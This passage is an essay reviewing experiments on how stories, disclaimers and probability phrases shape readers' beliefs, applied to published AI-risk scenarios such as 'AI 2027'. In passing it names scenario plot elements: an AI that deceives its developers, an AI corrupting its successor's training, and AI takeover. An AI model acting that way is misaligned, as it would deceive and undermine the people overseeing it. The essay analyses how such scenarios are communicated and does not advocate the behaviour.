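| Average change from 50%, one day later | 5.6 points | 12.3 points |
| Share of the effect lost | 73% | 32% |
| People who recalled the type and direction of the information | 27% | 61% |

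The statistics had slightly more effect than the stories at first, but less than half as much a day later. The published version, *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024), gives the same percentages for the loss of effect. Nobody received new information during that day, so the change must come from memory. Only 7% of people could repeat the statistic correctly, whereas 45% mentioned some descriptive detail from the story without being asked for any.

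Graeber and colleagues attribute the gap to interference from similar memories when people try to recall what they learned about a product. "4 of 13" is easy to confuse with other fractions, while nothing else in the experiment resembles the story of Justin's sushi. Several further experiments fit this explanation. The gap grew as the number of products rose from one to three and then to six, and the effect of stories faded more when the stories resembled one another. When people imagined a typical review to go with a statistic, the statistic affected their estimates no more than usual at first, but more of its effect remained a day later. There was almost no gap among people who correctly recalled what kind of information they had received and whether it was positive or negative.

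Strong feelings explain little of it. Stories with neutral content were still much easier to recall than statistics, at 49% against 27%.

A reader of *AI 2027* gets both kinds of information if they follow the links. If the results carry over, they will remember the stolen model and the committee vote much longer than the probability given for each year. They would probably forget a disclaimer sooner too, since it is short, abstract and similar to the disclaimers on other scenarios. But AI scenarios also resemble one another, so someone who has read five of them, each with a leading company, a rival in China and an AI that deceives its developers, may confuse them much as participants confused similar reviews.

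In a column about these experiments for the economics website VoxEU, Graeber and colleagues recommend giving people statistics shortly before they have to act and stories when there will be a delay. They also recommend pairing a statistic with an anecdote that agrees with it. A scenario author could follow this advice by putting the forecast in the plot, for instance by having a character explain why most people had expected the breakthrough to come three years later than it did.

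### Stories that readers know are irrelevant

Stories about products usually contain some real information, so it is hard to say how much they should influence people. Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) avoided this problem in *Learning From False Stories* by using information that should have had no effect.

They asked 1,500 people to estimate what percentage of analysts had given a hypothetical company a positive evaluation, again starting from 50%. Participants saw one analyst's verdict, either alone or with a paragraph of explanation, and knew there was an even chance that it was about a different company. After making an estimate, they learned whether the verdict was about a different company and estimated again. Anyone who learned that it was should have gone back to 50%.

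People ended up 1.3 percentage points away from 50%, in the direction of the verdict, after a bare verdict, and 4.2 points away after a verdict with an explanation. The explanation added 2.4 points for text and 3.5 for video, a difference that could be due to chance. In another version of the experiment, 1,000 people knew from the start that the information was irrelevant, and those who got the explanation still ended up 3.5 points away from 50%.

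Participants were also more confident after the explanations, although their estimates were further from the correct answer. About a third of the extra movement came from people who said the explanation hadn't influenced them. Musolff and colleagues think a vivid description shifts people's starting point by bringing similar companies to mind, and that people who discard the description don't know how to undo that shift.

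It's debatable whether these explanations are stories. In the example that Musolff and colleagues print, the analyst praises the company's leaders for their vision, discipline and calm but describes no events. An investment bank could put the same paragraph in a report. So the experiment compares an opinion given with reasons to one given without, and plain analysis written with enough enthusiasm might have the same effect. When Musolff and colleagues replaced the explanations with neutral ones, people ended up only 1.7 points away, which the researchers could not distinguish from the effect of a verdict with no explanation. An author who worries about persuading readers by accident could therefore keep a scenario's events but remove the gloomy language.

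A disclaimed scenario's authors believe that some of it bears on the real future, so readers may be right to change their estimates after reading it. The experiment shows only that readers who decide to ignore a text completely will probably still shift their estimates by a few points.

### Putting the reader in the story

If stories work by making a problem feel close, a story about the reader should work better than one about a stranger. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues tested this in *The As-If Machine* (2026) with software that helps people write about their own lives in a possible future. The software asks for personal details and uses a language model to write an opening. The participant then continues the story for six or seven minutes, accepting or rejecting short suggestions.

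An experiment on science funding had 1,007 American adults as participants. One group wrote about having to wait 14 months for a specialist because the government had cut the grants that train doctors. A second read a story, used in earlier research, about a girl cured of cancer by a new immunotherapy. A third used the software to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. Another experiment, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites, and its comparison story came from a NATO workshop.

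| Advantage of the personal story, in standard deviations | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Felt closeness, against the expert-written story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Felt closeness, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, against the expert-written story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, against unrelated writing | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.67 |

The effect on closeness was nearly the same for both topics, but the effect on attitudes was over three times as large for satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that this is because most people already had views about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellites. In the science funding experiment, the effects were also larger among people who knew little about the topic. The explanation is plausible, but the attitude questions also differed. The first experiment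 had two, and the second had seven, which Ashkinaze and colleagues chose partly because answers to the first two had barely changed.

AI is now more like science funding than satellite security, since nearly everyone has heard a lot about it. If this explanation is right, a personal story about losing one's job to AI would make the risk feel closer to most readers without changing their politics much. A story might have more effect if it were about something few people have considered, such as an AI that corrupts the training of its successor.

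The closeness scores need some caution because one question asked whether people could clearly imagine how cuts to science funding would affect them personally. They had just spent six minutes imagining that, so they were likely to say yes. The shift of half a standard deviation in attitudes to satellite security is more impressive, but Ashkinaze and colleagues measured attitudes straight after the task, so the study doesn't show whether the change lasted.

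Ashkinaze and colleagues also asked how absorbed people were. The software apparently increased absorption only by making the topic feel closer, and closeness was more strongly related to attitudes than absorption was. They measured closeness, absorption and attitudes at the same time, so they can't tell which caused which. Still, together with Oschatz and Marker's small estimate, these results suggest that researchers may have paid too much attention to absorption.

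Specific details both helped and hurt, with some participants saying the 14-month wait made the problem real and others saying they couldn't believe it. In the satellite experiment, the most common complaint was implausibility, and one person called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". That experiment still had the larger effect on attitudes, so readers can evidently find a scenario far-fetched and still want the government to act on it.

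These experiments show that a story about oneself, written with help, works better than a ready-made story about somebody else. They don't show that a story works better than a report, because both comparison groups read or wrote stories.

### From closeness to probability

Ashkinaze and colleagues call an event psychologically distant if it is far away in time, space or social connection, or if it is unlikely. They asked whether people could imagine an attack and see its effects on their own lives, but not how likely people thought an attack was.

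Some of these answers could easily change while others stayed the same. Suppose someone thinks there is a 2% chance of a serious satellite attack in the next ten years and assumes it would mean a day without navigation. While writing their story, they realize, as many participants did, that their bank card and phone might stop working too. They now think an attack would do ten times as much damage, so they rightly feel closer to the problem and want more money spent on it, but they still put the chance of an attack at 2%. A reader of an AI scenario can likewise become more worried for good reasons without thinking the scenario is more likely.

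Only Graeber and colleagues and Musolff and colleagues paid people for accurate estimates on a percentage scale. Their results don't support the simple view that stories mislead and statistics inform. In the experiment with product reviews, Graeber and colleagues calculated that the statistics should have shifted people's estimates by about 22 percentage points and the ratings in the stories by about 19. Both shifts were close to these amounts at first. A day later both were too small, but the shift from stories was closer to the calculated amount.

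Nobody in the experiment received both a story and a statistic about the same product, but if their effects simply add up, an alarming story would first move a reader up by 18.3 points and a reassuring statistic would move them down by 20.6, leaving them about 2 points below where they started. By the next day, 12.3 points of the story's effect and 5.6 of the statistic's would remain, so the reader would be about 7 points above where they started, more alarmed than the day before despite having received no new information.

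All the participants in Musolff and colleagues' experiment started from 50%, so it is also unclear how to apply these numbers to a reader who starts elsewhere. Irrelevant explanations moved the participants to about 54%. If the effect is a fixed number of points, a reader who gives an AI catastrophe a 5% chance would move to about 9%. If it instead multiplies the odds by a fixed amount, as evidence does in Bayes' theorem, the same reader would move to about 6%.

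## Experiments on whether readers heed a disclaimer

A disclaimer can change what readers believe only if they notice it, remember it and apply it to the right claims. Psychologists have tested whether readers do this by giving people the same story under different labels, or by warning them that a story contains mistakes. Other researchers have tested the small print in advertisements. None of these experiments used an AI scenario.

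### Fact, fiction and fake

Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, gave 97 undergraduates a nine-page story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death at a shopping mall. Some students got a version laid out like a newspaper, with a note saying that the events were recent and that an Ohio daily had reported them. Others got a version laid out like a literary magazine, with a note saying that it was a short story and that any resemblance to real people was coincidental. The students then answered questions about how much freedom psychiatric patients should have, how common stabbings are and how just the world is. The two groups' answers did not differ reliably.

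Many students had missed the label, although it was in bold at the top of the first page. When asked whether the story was fiction, 32 of them answered wrongly or said they didn't know. Among the 63 who answered correctly, the label made a difference on only one measure, how common they thought stabbings were. Unexpectedly, those who knew they had read fiction thought stabbings were more common.

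In another experiment, with 69 students, Green and Brock printed the label at the top of every page, but 25 students still misremembered it, and again it had no overall effect on beliefs. This time, among students who remembered the label correctly, those who thought the story was true gave answers closer to the story on two measures. The two experiments therefore gave different results for readers who notice the label, and neither had enough of these readers to settle the question. In two larger experiments, with 274 and 258 students, the label again generally made no difference.

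These students may not have made a mistake. An author who labels a story fiction doesn't claim that this child died at this mall, but may still know a lot about psychiatric patients. A student could therefore fully accept the label and still learn something from the story, as Lewis's account of fiction allows. To show that people ignore a disclaimer, researchers need to test one that removes any reason to believe the story.

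Appel and Malečkar, in *The Influence of Paratext on Narrative Persuasion*, added a third label to "news" and "fiction": "fake", for an untrue story whose author had passed it off as true. To check first that people understood the labels, they had 135 students rate the usefulness and trustworthiness of each kind of story from 1 to 5. News stories scored above 4 on both, fiction around 3 and fake stories around 2. So if labels have little effect, the reason is not that people confuse them.

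They then gave 186 members of a British online panel either a shorter version of the murder story, under one of the three labels, or an unrelated story by the same author. The unrelated story provided a baseline that Green and Brock's first two experiments lacked. Everyone in those experiments read about the murder, so equal answers under both labels could have meant that the story persuaded nobody.

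The murder story did persuade people. On a scale from 1 to 7, belief that psychiatric patients are dangerous averaged 3.90 after the unrelated story. It averaged 4.79 when the murder story was labelled non-fiction, 4.94 when it was labelled fiction and 4.46 when it was labelled fake. The "fake" label therefore reduced the story's effect by just over a third compared with "non-fiction" and by almost half compared with "fiction". The difference from "fiction" was statistically reliable, but the difference from "non-fiction" could be chance. Among people who said they enjoy thinking hard, "fake" clearly reduced belief compared with "non-fiction", but it made no clear difference among people who don't.

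The label "fake" still left more than half of the effect in place, even though it is more damning than any label a scenario author would print. A murder invented by a liar is no evidence about real patients, so it is much harder to say here that readers were learning something reasonable. Musolff and colleagues found a similar result with analysts' verdicts, where people kept using information that they knew was irrelevant.

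Some evidence suggests that readers do heed such labels. *Amazing but true*, which used story synopses, vignettes from websites, and narratives about relationships and war, found that readers relied more on stories presented as factual when updating their beliefs about the world. They also preferred stories that were presented as non-fiction but written like fiction, which is a fair description of *AI 2027*.

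### Warnings about mistakes

Elizabeth Marsh and Lisa Fazio used stories containing factual errors. In experiments of this kind, a character might mention in passing that the Atlantic is the world's largest ocean. Participants later take a general knowledge test, and the researchers count how often they name the Atlantic as the largest ocean.

*Learning errors from fiction* (2006) reports three attempts to get readers to repeat fewer of the errors they had read in stories. Warning students that the stories contained errors did not help. Dreyer's summary on the blog OnFiction, *Research Bulletin* (2013), adds that Marsh and Fazio varied when the warning came. Next, they warned everyone and gave some people stories written for eleven-year-olds, reasoning that easy prose would leave more attention for checking facts. That did not help either. People did repeat fewer errors when they were asked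 to press a key whenever they detected one as they read, although according to Dreyer they still repeated 5% of the ones they had noticed.

This suggests that people can check a story but mostly don't. *Memory of Fictional Information*, a theoretical paper, treats telling fact from fiction as a basic human ability and notes that children start pretend play at around 12 months. Readers presumably don't finish a novel believing that its hero exists. They are more likely to believe a remark in it about oceans or medicine, because the author seems to have had no reason to invent it.

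Scenarios contain many claims about the real world. A reader of *AI 2027* may remember that OpenBrain is invented and still come away with a belief about how many copies of a model a data centre can run. The reader can't tell from a disclaimer such as "This is one of many possible futures" whether that figure is a careful estimate or was chosen to suit the plot.

Marking the doubtful passages is not enough either. Eslick, Fazio and Marsh (2011), in *Ironic effects of drawing attention to story errors*, used red print for some of the phrases that readers needed to check. Readers were then more likely to repeat the errors. The red print showed where to look but not what was wrong, so it may have made the errors more memorable.

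Warnings work better when they are specific. *Using Popular Films to Enhance Classroom Learning* describes two experiments in which people studied accurate history texts and watched clips from popular films that partly contradicted them. Before each clip, they received a specific warning about the misinformation, a general warning or no warning. In a test a week later, people often recalled the film's version and attributed it to the text, but the specific warning substantially reduced this error.

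Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang (2010) studied a different problem, in which people keep relying on a report after it has been retracted, even when they remember the retraction well. Warning people in detail beforehand that retracted information tends to keep influencing them reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. A general reminder that the media don't always check facts was less effective.

The specific warnings before the films described problems in the material, while Ecker and colleagues warned participants about a weakness in their own reasoning. The disclaimer "A scenario, not a prediction" gives neither kind of warning, but a scenario author could add either one, by naming the steps they trust least or by telling readers that a vivid story will seem more probable than it is.

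### Two weeks later

Readers may also heed a disclaimer at first and then forget it. Psychologists call it a sleeper effect when a message becomes more persuasive with time. The usual explanation is that people forget their reason for distrusting the message before they forget the message.

Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, looked for a sleeper effect in fiction. They had 81 people in Cologne read either an unrelated story or one about a student whose kidnapping turns out to be a prank by his family and friends. The characters in the kidnapping story discuss 16 factual topics, and each reader's version was right about eight and wrong about eight. One false claim was that exercise weakens the heart and lungs. Half the participants rated their agreement with statements on these topics straight after reading, and the other half did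 so two weeks later.

On a nine-point scale, the false claims lowered people's agreement with the truth by 0.34 points immediately and by 0.61 points after two weeks. True claims made no reliable difference at either time, probably because people already believed them. Appel and Richter conclude that the persuasive effect of fiction grows over time.

The evidence for growth is weaker than their title suggests. Their statistical test compared the effects of true and false claims, and the gap between the two effects widened partly because agreement with the true claims happened to rise. For the false claims alone, the increase from 0.34 to 0.61 is about one and a half times its standard error, which could easily be chance with 29 people in each group. The experiment does provide good evidence that the effect lasted two weeks, which is striking for claims that most people could have rejected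 at once.

Appel and Richter also did not test whether forgetting caused the growth. They suggest testing this by reminding people, just before they answer, that the claims came from a story. If forgetting is responsible, the growth should disappear.

Neither Oschatz and Marker's meta-analysis nor Graeber and colleagues' experiment gives much reason to expect a sleeper effect, in which a scenario would become more persuasive over time. But a disclaimer can fail without one, because readers can simply forget it. About a third of Green and Brock's students could not correctly report the label minutes after reading it, so a reader who is still thinking about a scenario a month later may well have forgotten the preface.

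### "Results not typical"

Advertisers have used disclaimers for decades, often to qualify stories. In a testimonial, for example, a customer might describe losing a lot of weight or recovering from years of pain, while the small print says that results may vary. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising, wanted to know whether the small print works.

Hastak and Mazis (2003), in *The Effect of Consumer Testimonials and Disclosures on Ad Communication*, tested for the FTC whether readers heed a disclaimer. They recruited 200 users of dietary supplements in seven shopping malls. Most were 60 or older, and all had breathing problems, low energy or chronic pain. One group read only a letter praising a supplement in general terms. The others also read a booklet of 18 testimonials, and most of these booklets had a boxed notice in large bold type at the bottom of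 every page.

There were four notices. The long one said that the testimonials "do not imply that similar results will happen" and added several lines about medical claims. A short one kept only the first point. Another said that the testimonials came from a few people and added, "You are not likely to have similar results." The last said that the testimonials did not prove the product worked and that readers should not expect similar results.

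| | No notice | Long | Short | "A few people" | "Do not prove" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thought it helps breathing for half of users or more | 71% | 76% | 71% | 74% | 71% |
| Thought it raises energy for half or more | 71% | 97% | 82% | 86% | 74% |
| Thought it relieves pain for half or more | 79% | 82% | 76% | 71% | 68% |
| Correctly recalled the notice | n/a | 48% | 35% | 34% | 26% |

None of the notices significantly reduced the share of people who thought the supplement worked for at least half of its users. When interviewers asked what ideas were in the booklet, only one of the 132 people who had seen a notice mentioned it. When interviewers asked directly about a notice, between a quarter and a half could roughly describe its content.

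With about 35 people in each group, a difference would have to be around 20 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. The two bluntest notices may have reduced belief in pain relief by a useful amount, and there is some sign of this in the table, but the study was too small to confirm it. Hastak and Mazis acknowledge that the groups were small and warn that an advertisement with fewer testimonials might give different results.

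They also report that most people, whether or not they had seen a notice, said the booklet had claimed or implied that the supplement relieved pain. This is weaker evidence against disclaimers than it sounds, because the testimonials did claim that. Someone who had read the notice carefully and believed none of the testimonials should have given the same answer.

In 2009 the FTC removed a safe harbor from its advice to advertisers. The 1980 version had let them describe unusual results if they added a phrase such as "results not typical", according to the law firm Proskauer's summary, *FTC Guides Governing Endorsements*. An advertiser without evidence that a customer's experience is representative should now clearly disclose what people can generally expect, and must have evidence for that too. Jones Day's *The Effects and Implications of the Revised FTC Guides in Advertising* (2010) links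 the change to research suggesting that consumers pay little attention to such disclaimers and expect the exceptional results anyway.

The FTC did not ban disclaimers saying that a testimonial's results aren't typical. It accepted that a strong one might work in a particular advertisement, and its *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2009) are described in their own text as a basis for voluntary compliance with the law. But in *Life in the (Medi)fast lane* (2012), a post about a settlement with a diet company, the agency told marketers that "results will vary" disclaimers "aren't likely to disclaim anything".

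A customer who reads the old disclaimer, "Results not typical," learns that the woman who lost 50 pounds is unusual, but may still hope to lose 40. The new kind, such as "Most users lose about 5 pounds," gives the customer a typical result to expect. None of the four notices that Hastak and Mazis tested included a typical result, so their experiment shows why the FTC was unhappy with the old approach, but not that the new one works.

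### Past performance

Mutual funds advertise their best past returns and add a standard warning that past performance does not guarantee future results. Mercer, Palmiter and Taha tested this warning in *Worthless Warnings?* (2010). It did not reduce people's willingness to invest in the advertised fund or the returns they expected from it. A stronger warning that high returns generally don't last worked much better.

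The standard warning may fail because hardly anyone disagrees with it. An investor who thinks a fund has an 80% chance of beating the market again can accept that this isn't guaranteed and invest anyway. The stronger wording contradicts the investor's inference that a fund that did well will probably keep doing well.

"This is not a prediction" has the same weakness. A reader who thinks an AI takeover is 60% likely after reading a scenario doesn't regard it as certain, and neither does the author, so the disclaimer gives the reader no reason to change that estimate. If the author believed it, "We think progress will probably be slower than in this story" would give the reader a reason. It would also more easily pass the test that American courts apply to a company's cautionary language than the stock phrase would.

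One notice in the supplement study told people outright that they were unlikely to have similar results, but it did not clearly stop them from expecting such results. Two lines of text may be too little to offset praise from 18 grateful customers, or the study may have been too small to detect the benefit. An investor looking at an advertisement also has less to discount, since it contains only one impressive number. An AI scenario is more like the supplement booklet, because its author keeps giving readers reasons to believe it for many pages after the disclaimer.

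Moving the disclaimer closer to the claims does not seem to be enough. Hastak and Mazis put notices on every page of the booklet, and Green and Brock did the same with labels in their second experiment, but neither had much success. Marsh and Fazio's key-pressing task did work, but it had readers make a judgement about each error, which is demanding for anyone reading for pleasure. A note beside a doubtful step probably has to explain what is doubtful about it. *AI 2027* does this in an aside on why its forecast is less well grounded after 2026.

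### When nobody knows the answer

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew what a careful reader should have concluded. For example, the Atlantic is not the largest ocean, exercise does not weaken the heart, and somebody could count how many customers a supplement helps. Nobody can yet check whether a reader's beliefs about 2030 are correct, so applying the results to AI scenarios is an inference, which is safer for some results than for others.

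The findings about noticing and remembering disclaimers probably apply best to AI scenarios, because whether someone remembers a line at the top of a page has little to do with whether the rest of the page is true. AI scenarios are much longer than a nine-page story, and many people know them only from summaries and clips that leave the disclaimer out. But people who choose to read a long scenario may pay more attention than students who read a story for course credit, and some of them argue about its disclaimer for weeks.

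The findings about persuasion apply less well to AI scenarios, because a scenario with a disclaimer is not simply false. Marsh and Fazio warned people about errors to stop them relying on those errors. Yudkowsky and Soares want readers to discount how their story unfolds but accept its ending. Readers have ignored their disclaimer if they now expect an AI to release that particular virus, but not if they only think extinction is more likely than they did before.

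An experiment on AI scenarios would therefore have to ask about these beliefs separately. Researchers could give everyone the same scenario, vary only the disclaimer, and ask readers how likely they think the exact events are, how likely they think the ending is, and how confident the author seems about each. If "not a prediction" lowered only the author's perceived confidence, readers would have understood it as a remark about the author and still found the story as likely as before.

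## Probability labels: what words, numbers and silence convey

An author who worries that readers will ignore a disclaimer can tell them how likely the scenario is. "We give this about a 10% chance" is more informative than "this is not a prediction", because readers can compare it with their own estimate. Readers often understand probability words differently from the writers who use them. Numbers work better, though readers can still misinterpret a number if they don't know what it measures. When authors give no probability, readers tend to assume one themselves.

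### Tying words to numbers

In March 1951, American intelligence officials wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who worked on the estimate, recalls in his 1964 article *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him what odds they had in mind. Kent said about 65%, which shocked the official, who had assumed something much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

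Kent and a colleague drew up a chart that tied five phrases to ranges of probability. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", resisted, and one of them complained that the chart gave language a bogus precision. Kent gave up on getting it printed in the back of every estimate, but American intelligence agencies now have an official scale, set out in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) also called ICD 203. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, has its own scale.

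| Phrase, or nearest equivalent | Kent | ODNI | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% | 95–99% | over 99% |
| Very likely | n/a | 80–95% | over 90% |
| Likely, probable | 63–87% | 55–80% | over 66% |
| About even | 40–60% | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely, probably not | 20–40% | 20–45% | under 33% |
| Very unlikely | n/a | 5–20% | under 10% |
| Almost no chance | 2–12% | 1–5% | under 1% |

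The scales use different words for the same probability. A 60% chance is "likely" on the scale for American intelligence analysts but "about as likely as not" on the one for climate scientists. Intelligence analysts may not use their scale much. A former analyst writes in The Cipher Brief, a security news site, that they had written or edited thousands of assessments and that only a tiny percentage used the scale.

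Kent wanted analysts to use "possible" only for important events whose odds they could not estimate, and never with a modifier such as "serious". Readers then learn that they should make contingency plans, but not how likely the event is. Scenario authors often use "plausible" for much the same purpose. The think tank CFG, for example, describes its AI scenarios as "not predictive" but says they highlight "plausible trajectories".

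As Kent admitted, people also use "possible" to mean "fairly improbable". Wark surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers for *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*. They largely agreed on what "probable" meant, but not on "possible" or "might". So when a scenario is described as possible, readers can't tell whether its author would give it a 2% or 40% chance, or has no number in mind.

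ODNI also requires analysts to distinguish how likely an event is from how confident they are in the basis for that judgment. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times can be highly confident that its chance of landing heads is 50%, while someone who has thought about AI takeover for an afternoon might also put its probability at 50%, but with very little confidence. Under the directive, analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers could easily take "high confidence" to mean "very likely".

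Writers on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI risk, often begin with a line headed "epistemic status". It might say that the author is fairly sure of the argument but guessed the numbers, or that they wrote the post in one evening. The essayist Gwern Branwen uses a fixed set of labels adapted from a list meant for intelligence analysts, but most writers use their own words, so the line can be much more specific than "not a prediction". It also tends to mix likelihood and confidence, which ODNI separates. An author who puts "Epistemic status: speculative" above a story of AI takeover has told readers that the evidence is thin, but could think takeover 5% likely or 80% likely.

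### How readers understand the climate panel's words

The IPCC publishes definitions of its probability terms, so researchers can check whether readers understand them as intended. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 people from a university community to read 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and estimate the probability its authors had in mind. Some saw only the words, some could also click to open the panel's table of definitions, and others saw a numerical range beside each term.

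| Term | IPCC definition | Median estimate without numbers in the text | Median estimate with numbers in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Readers gave "unlikely" and "very unlikely" the same median estimate when the text had no numbers. A quarter of participants read "very likely" as less than 70%. Printing the numerical ranges beside the words reduced the share of estimates outside the panel's definitions from 53% to 41%. The table of definitions also helped, but less.

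Grammar probably explains little of the result. Half of the sentences with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" were double negatives that might have confused people, such as one saying it was very unlikely that heat waves would *not* become more frequent. But Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) found similar results in a much larger survey, covering 24 countries and 17 languages. According to a SciDev.Net report by Verma, Howgego and Padma, 27% of people who saw only the words understood them as the IPCC intended, compared with 40% of those who also saw numbers. The share of correct readings rose most at the extremes, from 19% to 37% for "very likely" and from 16% to 32% for "very unlikely".

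Strangely, most people still missed a range printed in front of them. Budescu suggested to Verma and colleagues that participants might have let their own beliefs about the climate influence their answers, despite instructions not to. Readers of AI scenarios could do the same. If an author gives a takeover a 10% chance, a reader who finds the idea absurd may remember the figure as 2%.

Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, recommends always printing numbers beside the words. He also wants the IPCC to change its definitions to fit how people normally use the words. His team derived new cutoffs from Americans' answers and tested them on British and Australian answers. About 40% of those answers fell within the new ranges, compared with 26% within the IPCC's own. One IPCC author, N. H. Ravindranath, told Verma and colleagues that he saw no reason for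 change, since none of the policymakers from 195 countries had seriously objected to the current terms. That is weak evidence, because people who misunderstand a term usually don't know it and so don't object, as happened with Kent's colleagues and "serious possibility".

If a scenario author calls human extinction "very unlikely", meaning less than 10%, many readers may think the chance is closer to a third. Such words can also make a risk sound smaller than the writer intends. Kent noticed that analysts who call a 30% chance of something important "improbable" sound more dismissive than they mean to. The psychologist Teigen describes such connotations, which a phrase conveys in addition to the odds, as "surplus" meanings. "There is a 30% chance of a takeover" and "a takeover is unlikely" could describe the same credence, but only the first sounds like a warning.

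### What "can" happen

Many scenarios contain claims about what AI can or could do, without giving a probability. In *Can > Will*, Teigen and Filkuková (2013) report four experiments on how people use such words. Participants saw how a quantity varied and completed sentences about it. When laptop batteries lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, participants wrote that a battery *will* last 1.5 or 2.5 hours, but that it *can* last 3.5. Few batteries lasted that long.

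A fifth experiment tested how people understand sentences with "can". Participants took the word to mean that the outcome was both possible and probable. Teigen and Filkuková call this a potential communication paradox, since speakers mostly use "can" for outcomes that are improbable because they are extreme. If an author writes that AI "can" put a fifth of office workers out of work by 2030, meaning that this is the worst they can imagine, readers might think the author expects it.

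The same person can call an unlikely outcome "possible" and then overestimate its probability. *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes* (Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen, 2023) describes an earlier study in which participants saw a distribution of sea-level rises. They chose 45 centimetres, which had a frequency of 10%, as a "possible" rise, then estimated that it had a 50% chance of happening.

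Juanchich and colleagues tested whether people prefer to talk about extremes in general or whether words like "possible" lead them to do so. They let 114 people choose both the probability phrase and the outcome. Only about 15% of the usable answers were about extreme outcomes, and most were about the most common one. So the attraction to extremes depends on the word, but people overestimate probabilities regardless of the word, since those who predicted the most common outcome also thought it more probable than it was. In later experiments, participants judged extreme predictions to be just as correct as predictions of the most common outcome, but less useful and more interesting. A scenario author who wants readers may therefore be tempted to write about extreme outcomes.

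Readers can also misunderstand "likely". *What is a “likely” amount?* (Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre, 2022) reports six studies with 2,228 participants, who called a central range of outcomes "likely" even when its probability was low, and then overestimated its chances. In one study, participants saw a curve of the possible costs of a road project, centred on £110 million. Some had to say which range of costs was "likely" and others which was "most likely". They gave nearly identical ranges, about £87–132 million for "likely" and £91–136 million for "most likely", even though a likely range in the official sense has to cover well over half of the curve, while the most likely one could be very narrow.

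If an author calls 2027 the most likely year for AGI, readers may remember that AGI was likely to arrive that year, even though the most likely year can have a probability of only 20%.

This effect may be stronger for bad outcomes than for good ones. *Interpretations of "can" and "will" in Consumer Communication About Risks and Benefits* (Filkukova and Teigen) reports five experiments with products such as cosmetics and drugs, in which people judged side effects that "can" happen to be more frequent than the intended benefits. Perhaps people assume that a company wouldn't mention a side effect unless it were fairly common. Readers may likewise assume that an author wouldn't describe a catastrophe at length unless it were fairly likely.

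### Ranges, vague caveats and trust

Authors sometimes avoid giving numbers because they think admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this with statistics about the present. In their first experiment, 1,122 people read about unemployment, tigers in India or global temperatures. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the UK. Another also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

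Trust in the number averaged 4.52 on a seven-point scale with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. Across four experiments, ranges lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and vague sentences lowered it by 0.55. Ranges had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the number. In a test with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website, putting a range beside the unemployment rate did not measurably reduce trust. The word "estimated" alone did not make people see a number as more uncertain, so an AI scenario author can't expect much from a single hedge like it.

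Forecasts might be different, because people already know that the future is uncertain. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, compared forecasts with estimates of the present in a May 2020 study of 2,309 people in the UK. Some read an estimate of current daily deaths from COVID-19, and others read a forecast for the coming week. The vague sentence again reduced trust in the number, from 4.12 to 3.76, while a range made no reliable difference. In a separate study, 10,519 people in 12 countries read about current hospital admissions, and a range slightly reduced their trust in the number.

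These results should reassure authors who are afraid to publish a range, but they also suggest that readers may not take much notice of it. The forecast in Kerr and colleagues' experiment was 591 deaths a day, with a range from 371 to 1,081, nearly twice the forecast. People who saw the range rated the forecast's uncertainty at 3.94 out of 7, and those who saw only "about 591" rated it at 3.99. The vague sentence, which contained much less information, raised the rating to 4.44. An author who mainly wants readers to doubt a date might do best to give the range and also say in words that it is wide.

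Both teams tested figures that statisticians had produced from data, not the kind of number that appears in AI scenarios. An estimated 10% chance of AI takeover comes largely from somebody's judgment, so readers might reasonably trust it less, with or without a range.

### Scenarios published without probabilities

Climate researchers have argued for decades about the choice to publish scenarios without probabilities. In 2000 the IPCC published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions, which differed in their assumptions about population, economic growth and technology. It declined to say which were more likely. The following year, it used them to project that the world would warm by between 1.4 and 5.8°C by 2100.

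In *Nature* in 2001, the climatologist Stephen Schneider criticized the failure to give probabilities. Officials deciding how much to spend on preventing 5°C of warming need to know whether its probability is nearer 1% or 30%. Schneider argued that if the experts won't tell them, they will estimate the probabilities themselves, with less knowledge. He showed that two reasonable-looking ways of doing so gave quite different chances of passing the same threshold.

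Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied in the same journal. They argued that natural scientists get probabilities from repeated observations, but nobody can rerun the twenty-first century. Each scenario is a long chain of "what if" assumptions about what societies will do, and the assumptions can't be freely recombined. They feared that probabilities would hide real uncertainty behind the opinions of selected experts.

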